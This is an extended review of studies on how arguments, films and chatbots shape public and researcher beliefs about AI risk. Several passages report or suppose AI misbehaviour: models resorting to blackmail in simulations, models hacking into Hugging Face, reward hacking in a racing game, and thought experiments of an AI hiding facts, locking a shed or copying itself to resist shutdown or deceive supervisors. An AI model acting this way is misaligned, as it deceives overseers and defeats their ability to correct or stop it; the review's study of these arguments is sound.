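Some objections to AI risk, however, are general claims that a single case can refute. The Hugging Face incident, for instance, is a counterexample to the claim that machines only ever do what people tell them to. This may be why the story impressed the focus groups. If so, it should persuade people who hold that objection but have little effect on those who doubt AI risk for other reasons.

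There is some evidence that facts also matter on subjects less settled than the moon landings. In the British study of political persuasion, the most effective strategy was to have the AI use a lot of facts and evidence. Policy arguments usually involve predictions, so they are closer to arguments about AI risk than debates about 9/11 are.

### Chatbots that argue about AI

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot about existential risk and measured how their beliefs changed. The nearest attempt is informal: Mikhail Samin's *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (2025) presented a chatbot designed to find out why someone doubts that AI could kill everyone and answer that objection. Users rated its replies from "not at all" helpful to "completely changed my mind", apparently on a scale from 0 to 10. The median of 24 ratings was 5.

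These ratings are weak evidence about persuasion. Samin had no comparison group, and he acknowledged that people who leave a rating may be unusual. One person who gave a zero was already convinced. Another reader caught the chatbot attributing a 69% figure to a paper that doesn't contain it.

When a reader asked whether the method could also spread false beliefs, Samin replied that it only worked if the chatbot was right, because most of the conversations were about the actual arguments. The conspiracy experiments suggest that the method can work even when the chatbot is wrong. Samin did worry that someone could alter his instructions to make the chatbot argue for anything, so he kept them private.

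Three larger studies are related to the subject but did not test arguments about extinction. *P(doom) versus AI optimism* describes a June 2023 experiment in which Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned some of 402 Americans to spend at least ten minutes with a chatbot before answering questions about AI. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", according to Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. Hedrih does not report whether the chat made any difference. The experiment also did not vary which arguments participants heard.

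In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to a chatbot about policy proposals or, for comparison, about travel. Just over half of the 65 proposals concerned chatbots themselves, such as how human-like they should be. Individual answers on those proposals moved an average of 1.3 points, up or down, on an eleven-point scale. The overall shifts tended to match those in earlier citizens' assemblies, where people had read balanced material and questioned experts. The travel group's shifts showed no such match. This suggests that the policy conversations gave people some of the reasons they would have heard in a careful discussion.

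In November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues asked 746 people to divide a budget between four AI safety priorities (*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*). After a discussion with AI agents, people moved an average of 15.4% of the budget. When an agent interviewed them and then took part in the discussion on their behalf, they still moved 13.9%. Much of this movement may be noise, since few people would divide a budget exactly the same way twice, and the study had no comparison group that repeated the task with nothing in between.

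The conspiracy method would need few changes to test arguments about AI. Participants would give their p(doom) and their main reason for it. One chatbot would respond with documented incidents, another with experts' warnings and a third with stories, while a comparison group talked about something else. Other participants would talk to chatbots that argued the opposite side under the same rules. If evidence moved people equally far in both directions, the experiment would have measured how easily a chatbot can sway them, not which side has the better case.

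## Science-fiction images and human-like descriptions of machines

Members of Engagious' focus groups brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* while discussing AI, and some AI researchers dismiss the danger because it sounds like a film. Perhaps people accept or reject claims about machine goals because of films they have seen, and the arguments themselves make little difference. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* regarded science fiction as the biggest influence on how the public sees AI. They most often cited *The Terminator*, in which a military AI system called Skynet tries to wipe out humanity, and one spoke of "sci-fi-inspired fear".

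### Three ways films could affect beliefs

Science-fiction films might affect how people respond to warnings about intelligent machines in three ways. They might make people afraid of the machines, and so likely to accept any warning that matches their fear. They might lead people to treat a serious warning as entertainment because it reminds them of a film. Or they might make an argument about misaligned goals easier to follow, because people have already seen a machine act against its makers on screen.

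The three versions make different predictions about an experiment with film pictures:

| Version | Film picture alone | Film picture beside a written warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Raises concern | Raises concern further |
| Dismissal | Has little effect | Weakens the warning |
| Ready picture | Has little effect | Strengthens the warning |

Reasons matter most in the ready-picture version. Someone who has watched the computer HAL refuse to let an astronaut back into the ship in *2001* still needs a reason to think that real AI systems would do such a thing. In the other two versions, a good argument would be no more persuasive than a bad one that reminded people of the same film.

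### Film robots beside a one-sentence warning

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* describes an experiment that combined pictures with short texts. The National Opinion Research Center, which ran the survey in March 2020, questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,936 US adults. Everyone read a definition of AI. The researchers also randomly assigned each person one of four texts and one of four sets of pictures, which made 16 groups. The picture sets were:

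- no pictures
- virtual assistants: an Amazon Echo Dot and the Siri logo
- personal robots: two real, vaguely human-shaped machines
- frightening film AIs: a Terminator robot, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film

Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI altogether. The researchers averaged the answers on a scale from 0 (strongly against AI) to 4 (strongly in favour).

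| Text | Average support |
|---|---|
| AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many problems | 2.59 |
| Both the hopeful sentence and the warning | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and could end humanity | 2.41 |

The text had a larger effect than the pictures, but both effects were small. The only statistically significant difference between texts was 0.18 points, between the hopeful sentence and the warning. Averaged over the four texts, the pictures had no clear effect.

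Text accounted for about 0.6% of the variation in people's answers, pictures for 0.2%, and the way the two combined for another 1.2%. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the warning and saw the film AIs, and highest, at 2.70, among those who read the hopeful sentence and saw the virtual assistants.

The warning seems to have lowered support mainly when people also saw film AIs such as the Terminator. Everyone who read the warning averaged 2.41, and those who also saw the film AIs averaged 2.22, so the rest must have averaged roughly 2.48. That is almost the same as the 2.50 average for people who read neither sentence.

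Some of this may be luck. With about 120 people in each of 16 groups, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by about 0.3 points even if the texts and pictures had no effect, and the actual difference was 0.48. The researchers also hadn't predicted whether text and pictures would work together, so the result needs repeating.

As it stands, this result counts against the dismissal version, because a film picture made the warning more effective. It also counts against a simple fear version, under which the pictures alone should have lowered support. The ready-picture version fits best, but the picture may have made the warning more frightening without making it clearer, and the researchers didn't measure fear or understanding.

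The warning also asserted that AI could end humanity without explaining how, and support for developing AI is not the same as a belief about what AI will do. A more relevant test would use the gardening robot that locks the shed to avoid being switched off. Different groups of readers would see the explanation with a picture of a Terminator, a picture of the shed or no picture, then explain the argument in their own words and estimate how likely such behaviour is in real AI systems.

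### Calling a weapon a "killer robot"

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public. Political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in an experiment published in 2018, which they describe on the website Good Authority.

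Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half answered afterwards. If a reminder of science fiction makes people more hostile to the weapons, the first group should have opposed them more. The researchers also examined whether the words "killer robots" increased opposition.

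Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the whole sample. Carpenter had found the same for the label in an earlier survey, and concluded that people fear killer robots because the robots are scary, regardless of what they are called.

In Young and Carpenter's study, only the most avid science-fiction fans were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and they were even more opposed if they answered questions about films before questions about the weapons. Their higher opposition overall doesn't show that films caused it, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign what people had watched. The increase among fans who were asked about films first is better evidence of an effect, because the order of the questions was random.

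However, there can't have been many such fans. If they made up a tenth of the sample, each half would have included about 50, and the two groups would have had to differ by nearly 20 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

When participants explained their opposition in their own words, they gave moral and tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter take this as a sign that the public fears the weapons themselves. That seems likely, although someone whose unease began with a film may not know it and may sincerely give a moral reason.

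The experiment is only indirect evidence about machine goals. A government that builds an autonomous weapon intends it to kill, so opposition to these weapons is closer to the misuse argument than the misalignment argument. Still, the result makes it less likely that mentioning killer robots is enough to turn ordinary people against a technology.

### Machines that "think" and "decide"

Writers often say that an AI system thinks, wants or tries, which can suggest a human-like machine even if the text never mentions a film. Critics worry that such anthropomorphic language misleads people about what the systems can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language changes readers' opinions.

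The study recruited Americans without a background in computer science through Prolific and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading one of five packets of articles. Four packets were neutral explanations, seven or eight pages long. Two of these described large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two described recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. For each technology, one packet described the system in human-like terms and the other did not.

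Hou and colleagues counted a description as human-like if it had either of two features:

- a verb strongly associated with people, such as "craft" where "produce" would do
- the AI as the one acting, and not as a tool that someone uses

For example, one packet said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer packet said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

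The fifth packet, "Doomsday", contained severe warnings. It included parts of an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's fears, and a report of simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Hou and colleagues added it to check whether a single reading session could change people's views at all.

| Question | Effect of human-like language | Change after the Doomsday packet |
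|---|---|---|
| Is AI good or bad for society? | Evidence of no difference | Clearly more negative |
| Can testing make AI safe? | Evidence of no difference | Less confident |
| Could humans lose control of AI? | Evidence of no difference overall, unclear for language models | Unclear |
| Will AI replace human workers? | Evidence of no difference | Evidence of no change |
| Are users or developers responsible for harm? | Evidence of no difference | Evidence of no change |

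The table can distinguish "no difference" from "unclear" because Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. A factor close to one means the data don't clearly favor either hypothesis. For the question about society, the hypothesis that the Doomsday packet changed people's answers predicted the data about 147,000 times better than the hypothesis that it didn't. For the question about workers, the hypothesis of no change predicted the data seven times better.

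When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between human-like and plain language on 12 of their 13 measures. The evidence was unclear on the other measure, whether AI will match human teachers. With about 360 people reading each kind of language, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it could have missed a smaller one. The gap between the hopeful sentence and the warning in the film-image experiment was slightly smaller than that. Repeated exposure over years might also have a larger effect than a single session.

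Hou and colleagues suggest that what a text says may matter more than its style. Their results are consistent with this, but their evidence on style is stronger than their evidence on content. They compared human-like language with plain language in randomly assigned groups, but tested the Doomsday packet by comparing the same 97 people before and after reading it. The questions about safety testing also changed after the reading, which may explain some of the fall in confidence. The question about society did not have this problem, and its result is too large to be chance.

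The unclear result for loss of control is more surprising. The Doomsday packet covered AI systems that seek power and drift from their original goals, and readers came away with a worse opinion of AI. But it isn't clear that they became more likely to agree with statements such as "people may be unable to turn advanced AI off". With 97 readers and different statements before and after, the study could easily have missed a moderate change. Still, a warning can evidently make people dislike AI without clearly convincing them of the particular danger it describes.

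These results give little reason to think that words such as "wants" and "tries" persuade people. Removing them from a campaign leaflet will probably not make it much less persuasive or alarming. This is an inference, though, because the four explanatory packets contained no argument about machine goals. In the self-preservation argument, "wants" might have more effect, because it encourages the mistaken idea that the argument depends on consciousness. "Selects plans in which it stays on" is clumsier but doesn't encourage that mistake.

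It is easier to change the verb in a description of AI than to change who acts. The plain packets describe people using AI as a tool, but the misalignment argument is about systems that do things nobody asked them to do. It would be hard to make that argument in a text that always described AI as someone's tool.

### Stories about the reader's own life

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested stories that participants wrote with an AI system about their own lives, a more personal kind of story than films. The two scenarios, cuts to science funding in the United States and a cyberattack on satellites, were not about AI.

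The system worked as follows:

1. The participant answered questions about their circumstances.
2. The AI wrote an opening in which the event began to affect that person, predicted further consequences and planned a plot.
3. The participant continued the story, and the AI suggested a few words whenever they paused.
4. The participant accepted or ignored each suggestion.

In the funding scenario, participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly assigned other people to read an expert's story on the same subject or to write with the AI about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effects of the personal story in standard deviations.

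| Outcome and comparison | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite attack (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The issue feels closer, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| The issue feels closer, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for action, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for action, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

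The personal stories made both issues feel much closer, but they substantially changed support for action only on satellites. People who knew little about science funding became somewhat more supportive, while those who knew more hardly changed their views. Stories may therefore have the most effect when they describe a danger that people have not thought about before. Extinction from AI could be such a danger, or films could already have made it too familiar for one more story to matter.

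These results differ from those of the experiments on conspiracy theories, in which a chatbot that used stories and appeals to feeling instead of facts had little effect, probably because the two measured different things. The chatbot was meant to change what people thought had happened, while the questions about satellites were about how important the issue was, how much to spend on it and whether people would oppose cuts. A vivid story about a commute without navigation can show people how an attack would affect them, but gives them little reason to think that one will happen. Similarly, a story about an AI takeover could make people care more about preventing it without improving the case that AI will have dangerous goals.

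A full-length film can also give people a clearer idea of robots without frightening them. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot & Frank*, about an ageing thief and his robot helper, or a film about a man who says he has built a time machine. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are. People with a clearer idea tended to feel more connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected tended to be more willing to buy or use one. The pattern held two weeks later.

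With fewer than 30 students per film, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. It also concerned a friendly household robot, so it doesn't show how *The Terminator* affects people. But it supports one part of the ready-picture version, that fiction can make an unfamiliar machine easier to imagine. Whether the picture attracts or alarms people presumably depends on the film.

### People who watch a lot of science fiction

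An experiment can test the effect of watching one more film like The Terminator, but not the effect of years of exposure, because researchers can't assign half the participants a childhood without such films. Surveys of viewing habits do cover years of exposure, but people choose what they watch, so a link between films and beliefs may reflect differences between people who like science fiction and people who don't.

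*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) draws on the same sample of 1,936 Americans as the film-image experiment, and the Charles Koch Foundation funded both studies. When asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 11% of respondents mentioned science fiction, and fewer than 2% mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet. About 3% mentioned a takeover or the end of the world. Only 1% mentioned both a film and any kind of danger. Many answers were just a word or two, so more respondents may have had films in mind without saying so.

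People's support for AI was unrelated to how much science fiction they watched. When the survey team interviewed 1,205 of the respondents again in the autumn of 2020, the change in their support was also unrelated to how much they watched. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that years of frightening films make people fear AI, unless friendly film robots cancel out the hostile ones.

Brewer and colleagues did find that the role of science fiction depended on what else people did:

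- Among people who regularly followed technology news, science-fiction fans ended up more supportive of AI than people who rarely watched it (2.89 compared with 2.30 on the scale from 0 to 4).
- Among fans, those who regularly talked about technology ended up much less supportive than those who rarely did (1.77 compared with 2.65).

News coverage at the time was mostly positive about AI, while conversations may have focused on the more dramatic, menacing films. As with the pictures, how people interpret fiction seems to depend on what they read or hear alongside it. But these patterns, together with a third that didn't involve science fiction, explained less than 1% of the variation in later attitudes.

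Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022). About 19% thought AI could take over the world. People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to think so than other respondents.

In the survey, 24% of people who considered entertainment's portrayal of AI realistic believed AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who considered it unrealistic. Nader and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but with 455 and 175 people in the two groups, a gap that wide would appear by chance almost one time in five. Even if the link is real, the causation may run the other way, because people who already expect a takeover will naturally find films about one more realistic. Those who found the portrayals realistic were also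 more optimistic about the future of AI, which we would not expect if such films made people fear it.

### The wrong picture

Interviews give a better idea of how people use films when they think about AI. In *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), 60 university students in Budapest, none studying a technical subject, described the best and worst futures with AI they could imagine and, separately, what they expected to happen. The students described bad futures easily, often with the help of films, but struggled to give any detail about good ones. About a third used a film as shorthand, including one who answered "Like the Matrix!" when asked to imagine a very negative distant future.

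The students generally didn't take the films as predictions, but they thought milder versions of the same problems might be real. Three-quarters said they didn't like science fiction, so these images evidently reach people who don't seek them out. The study had no comparison group of people who had never encountered such films, so it can't show that films caused the students' expectations.

Familiar science-fiction images can also mislead. One student imagined a civil war between humans and robots, with cities in flames, but the misalignment argument does not require an army or hatred. People who judge the argument by its resemblance to *The Terminator* are judging a different claim, and they may accept the argument because they find the war exciting or reject it because they find the war absurd.

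Some people separate AI risk from its portrayal in films. Nader and colleagues showed clips from *Terminator 2* to focus groups of students and university staff. One participant thought an AI catastrophe was realistic but said it would look nothing like the films. The participant described a system, brilliant in one way and very stupid in another, that would "accidentally turn the world into ash" while trying to optimise some product.

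## What machine-learning researchers found convincing

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022 and often heard them complain that the public imagines killer robots. Researchers can check the technical steps of an argument about machine goals, which most survey respondents cannot, so their reactions should be better evidence of its quality. But their careers in AI may make them reluctant to think it dangerous. Most evidence about their reactions dates from 2022 to early 2025, when there were far fewer examples of AI systems misbehaving.

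### Two arguments in 97 conversations

Gates found nearly all the participants by emailing researchers who had papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The email asked for their views on AI's benefits and risks but didn't mention AI safety, so that it wouldn't attract only people who were already worried. Gates recalled that fewer than 5% replied. They were probably friendlier and less busy than their colleagues. Gates paid them for a 40-to-60-minute video call.

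Gates's 2022 talk about the interviews explains the three main questions. The first was when, if ever, artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, meaning roughly an AI with the mental abilities to run a company. The other two asked researchers to imagine such an AI chief executive:

- **Misalignment.** The owner tells the AI to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. But engineers struggle to translate human values into mathematics that a system can optimise. Will highly intelligent systems fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and is this dangerous?
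- **Self-preservation.** The AI notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. It needs human approval, so it writes a one-page memo that leaves out some of the facts. Will highly intelligent systems have an incentive to avoid being switched off or restricted, and is this dangerous?

Of the 95 researchers who responded to the misalignment argument, 55 (58%) called it valid at some point. Of the 91 who responded to the self-preservation argument, 55 (60%) called it valid at some point. Among academics, 44% accepted both arguments.

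Fifty-eight people called the misalignment argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 must have called it both valid and invalid. The analysis counted those people as accepting it. One person did most of the labelling, and nobody checked all of it. The interviews show that researchers were divided, often within a single conversation, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

Whether researchers accepted the arguments depended heavily on whether they thought AGI would ever arrive. Most who thought it never would rejected at least one of the arguments, although many who did expect AGI rejected one too. Gates (2023), in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, describes belief in AGI as roughly a prerequisite for worrying about the risk. Some researchers visibly shifted on whether AGI would arrive. Of the 30 who said at some point that it would never happen, 9 also gave an estimate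 of when it might, and in the four cases checked, the estimate came later in the conversation. When people thought that machines could never match human creativity, Gates often replied that evolution had produced human intelligence, and that engineers are more efficient than evolution in many ways.

### What the researchers objected to

Gates argued back, and the talk records many of the replies.

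| Objection | Gates's reply |
|---|---|
| Normal progress in AI will solve the problem | It may not, given who is developing the systems and what their goals are |
| Humans have conflicting values too | Most humans have little power, and they resemble one another far more than an AI would resemble them |
| Developers will test systems and fix the faults | A system that avoids being switched off may leave only one chance to get its goals right |
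| People can physically stop it | A system that reasons as well as a person may expect this and copy itself to the internet |
| Humans or other AI systems will supervise it | Supervision would help, but a system that thinks better than its supervisor could deceive them |
| Nobody has to tell the AI that it can be shut down | It would probably work this out from its experience of the world |
| Nobody can predict the failures of such distant systems | This is reasonable if AGI is centuries away, but it might be only 10 to 40 years away |

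The two most common objections to the self-preservation argument were that designers wouldn't give a system such goals and that someone would be supervising it. Seventeen people said misuse was the bigger problem, and 11 said that AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Russia invaded Ukraine while the interviews were under way, and Gates thinks this influenced some answers.

Several replies assume an AI much more capable than any that existed in 2022. A researcher who doubts that anyone will build such a system has no more reason to accept these replies than the original argument. Gates conceded that AI systems of the time showed nothing like self-preservation. Some researchers said they would need to see examples in existing systems before they considered working on the problem. Today Gates could mention the simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail, or the models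 that hacked into Hugging Face.

The interviews offer weak evidence that familiar examples help persuade researchers. Researchers in reinforcement learning, who train systems by rewarding them, often see a system earn its reward in a way nobody wanted. In one well-known case, a boat in a racing game circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race. About 70% of reinforcement-learning researchers accepted the misalignment argument, compared with 43% of those in computer vision. The two groups were much closer on the self-preservation argument, which had no such examples, at 58% and 53%. But each group had only about 19 people, so the pattern could easily be due to chance, and Gates warns against trusting any of the comparisons between fields.

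*AI Safety Arguments* (2023) describes an interactive website that Lukas Trötzmüller and Gates later built from the objections. A visitor reads an argument, chooses an objection from a list and gets a counterargument. Trötzmüller and Gates worried that this format might make some visitors more resistant, because they can choose from only a few objections and then face a lot of text about why they are wrong. The written rebuttals that worked against conspiracy theories were tailored to each person, so a website with a fixed list may not do as well.

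### Half reported a lasting effect

At the end of July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the participants. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work.

These are large numbers for a single conversation, and the high response rate means they don't come only from the most enthusiastic participants. At a minimum, they suggest that half of the researchers still thought the conversation had mattered to them. But the researchers weren't asked which belief had changed, by how much or in which direction. Someone who had never thought about the self-preservation argument and now had a firm reason to reject it could truthfully answer "yes".

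Among those who replied to the email, about 60% of the 35 sceptics reported a lasting effect, compared with 45% of the 47 people who had accepted the misalignment argument. The gap could be due to chance, but it makes it hard to interpret the 51% as the share of people who were persuaded.

"Lasting effect" also seems to have meant less than a change of mind. During the interviews, Gates asked some participants whether they had changed their mind about anything, and 24 of the 58 who answered (41%) said they had. Those 24 were much more likely than the others to report a lasting effect later, but so did 7 of the 19 who had said "no" and later replied to the email. The 41% may be too high, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. If nobody else did, the share among all participants was 25%.

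The replies also can't show that the interview caused the change, because there was no comparison group of researchers who had talked to Gates about something else. Several impressive AI systems appeared in April and May 2022, including DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions, and Gato, which could play video games, hold a conversation and control a robot arm. A researcher whose views changed that spring might have credited the interview for a change that was due more to the new systems. Participants also knew who was asking, and Gates had paid them and argued with them for most of an hour.

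The reports from the 12 people who did something new at work are harder to dismiss, because an action is easier to remember accurately than a shift in belief. Almost none of the 12 had heard of AI alignment before the interview. Oddly, none had told Gates they might be interested in working on it. The email had no question about what the actions were, so they could have been anything from a new research project to a talk with a colleague.

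### Eight texts for 28 conference authors

In an interview, people may respond to the interviewer as well as the argument. Gates and Collin Burns used written and recorded material instead. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) reports the answers of 28 researchers, randomly selected from those with papers at three large conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Each was asked to go through the same eight pieces, about three and a half hours of material. They gave each piece three ratings from 1 to 7, for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

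The table gives the combined order for seven of the pieces.

| Place | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| First | Jacob Steinhardt, machine-learning researcher | How to think about future AI systems, given that larger systems can behave in new ways |
| Second group | Vael Gates, not an AI researcher | The talk about the interviews |
| Second group | Sam Bowman, machine-learning researcher | Why researchers who work on language should engage with AI safety |
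| Third group | John Schulman, machine-learning researcher | Common arguments about alignment |
| Third group | Stuart Russell, AI researcher | A short overview of the problem |
| Second from last | Ajeya Cotra, analyst at Open Philanthropy | How modern AI systems could become dangerously misaligned |
| Last | Joe Carlsmith, philosopher | A detailed case that highly advanced AI is a serious risk |

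Participants preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. In their comments they asked for evidence and realism, and complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces were popular among effective altruists, so Gates and Burns concluded that arguments that convince people who are already worried may not convince researchers.

Steinhardt, whom Field quotes, describes the difference in taste as one between an engineering approach and a philosophical approach. The engineering approach starts with problems that existing systems have, or with small problems likely to grow. The philosophical approach deals with very advanced systems in the abstract and allows thought experiments that no current system could carry out. A researcher trained in the engineering approach may reject a thought experiment because nobody can test it, even without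 finding a mistake in it. Forecasters who distrust long chains of reasoning have a similar complaint.

The preference may also reflect status. One reader of the results suggested giving participants the same texts with the authors' names swapped, since a remark that sounds deep from a respected colleague can sound speculative from a stranger. Gates agreed that status probably matters, but pointed out that someone outside the field gave the second-placed talk. However, that talk consisted largely of other researchers' opinions, and participants knew that Gates was running the survey and hadn't paid them yet. Gates doubts that knowing this made them favour the talk, because they criticised the material freely.

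With 28 participants, only the larger gaps in the ranking mean much. If the difference between a person's ratings of two texts had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the texts' average ratings would have to differ by 0.7 points on the seven-point scale to be statistically significant. All participants also got the texts in the same suggested order. Tiredness can't explain the low ratings for Carlsmith and Cotra, because Gates and Schulman came later and were rated higher. But Carlsmith and Cotra came straight after Steinhardt, and participants may have rated them lower by comparison.

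### The favourite said least about extinction

Several readers of the study noticed that Steinhardt's posts make no explicit claims about existential risk and barely mention alignment. One said that an article with nothing to do with AI risk could have won. Another guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt and carry on as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a research field and what its main arguments are.

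The objection is good, because none of the three questions was about whether anyone's mind had changed. Combining the ratings makes the problem worse. Suppose a researcher gives one piece 6 for liking, 3 for agreement and 6 for information, and another piece 4, 5 and 4. If the three ratings count equally, the first piece averages 5 and the second 4.3, although she agrees with the second much more.

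Gates and Burns's supporters could reply, as one reader did in the discussion, that an uncontroversial text may still start people thinking and make them more receptive to the full argument a year later. Another reader was alarmed by this and said people should choose arguments because they are true, not because they are easy to accept. The first answered that honest sceptics could use the same approach to argue the other side, and that the better arguments should then win. Nobody followed up with the 28 authors, so there is no evidence on whether Steinhardt's readers moved closer to worrying about extinction.

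### Four readings and no clear effect

Field asked participants about their beliefs before and after a reading. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and roughly 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study. Of the 111 participants, 87 continued past the reading to the last part of the survey.

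The survey software randomly assigned each person one of four texts:

- an excerpt by Russell that summarises the case for worrying about alignment
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a famous warning that is mainly about other technologies
- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future
- a Wired article about preventing malicious use of AI, which served as the control because it mentions neither AGI nor extinction

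Participants rated nine statements before and after the reading, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI more strictly than Gates had, as AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists. The table shows the ratings from before the reading.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
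|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
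| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

After the reading, participants were slightly more concerned about catastrophic risks, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The four texts had similar effects. Participants found Russell's excerpt the most plausible, although a short piece by Russell had ranked only in the middle of Gates and Burns's list. Some readers of predictions about rapid progress complained that the predictions naively extended a line on a graph, and one saw only "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

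Field suggests that experts hold robust worldviews that a short text can't shift. That may be true, but the study was too small to show it. With about 22 people per text, it could reliably detect only a difference of around 0.7 points on the five-point scale, even if adjusting for each person's first answers removed about half of the random variation. A difference that large would require, for example, seven in ten readers to move up a whole point while the control group stayed the same. Also, only two of the four texts made a sustained argument about AI, and some participants had surely seen that argument before. The result makes a large shift in views unlikely, but a moderate one is still quite possible.

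### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

The answers people gave before the reading are more informative. Those who thought future AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think that humans could switch them off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People who held it wanted AGI sooner and knew less of the AI safety literature. The "uncontrollable agent" view is that advanced AI is more like a new species than software, that self-preservation drives will emerge on their own, and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

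The labels are helpful as long as readers don't assume that experts fall into two separate camps. Field identified them from correlations between answers, and the same correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly between the extremes. Academics' average answers to the tool statements are all close to 3, which would fit either a divided group or one with many people in the middle.

The table also shows that safety researchers and academics gave similar answers about whether self-preservation drives would emerge (3.71 and 3.35) but disagreed much more about the off switch (1.29 and 2.93). Many academics evidently expected some AI systems to resist being switched off, but also expected people to succeed in switching them off. This fits the interviews, in which researchers often replied that they could physically stop the system or supervise it. A text that carefully explains why a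 machine would try to stay on may therefore be arguing for something that half of its expert readers already accept, when the harder step is to show that the machine could succeed.

One caution about these comparisons is that fewer than a dozen of the participants were safety researchers.

### Whether unfamiliarity makes experts sceptical

Many of the experts barely knew the subject's vocabulary. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, while 21% knew it fairly well or better. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which is too low.) Similarly, 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Even so, 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge. Since at most 37% knew more than the name of instrumental convergence, at least 14% expected something close to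 its conclusion without knowing the concept.

Field found that people who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks, although the correlation was weak (−0.23). He suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

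The reverse is at least as plausible, since people who worry about AI are more likely to read about it than people who think the danger is absurd. The pattern could also come from a few committed safety researchers, who made up about 9% of the sample and averaged about 1.7 points lower than everyone else on the statement about overstated risks. If their familiarity with instrumental convergence was also 2.5 points higher on the five-step scale (an invented but realistic figure), they alone would create a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among the other 91%.

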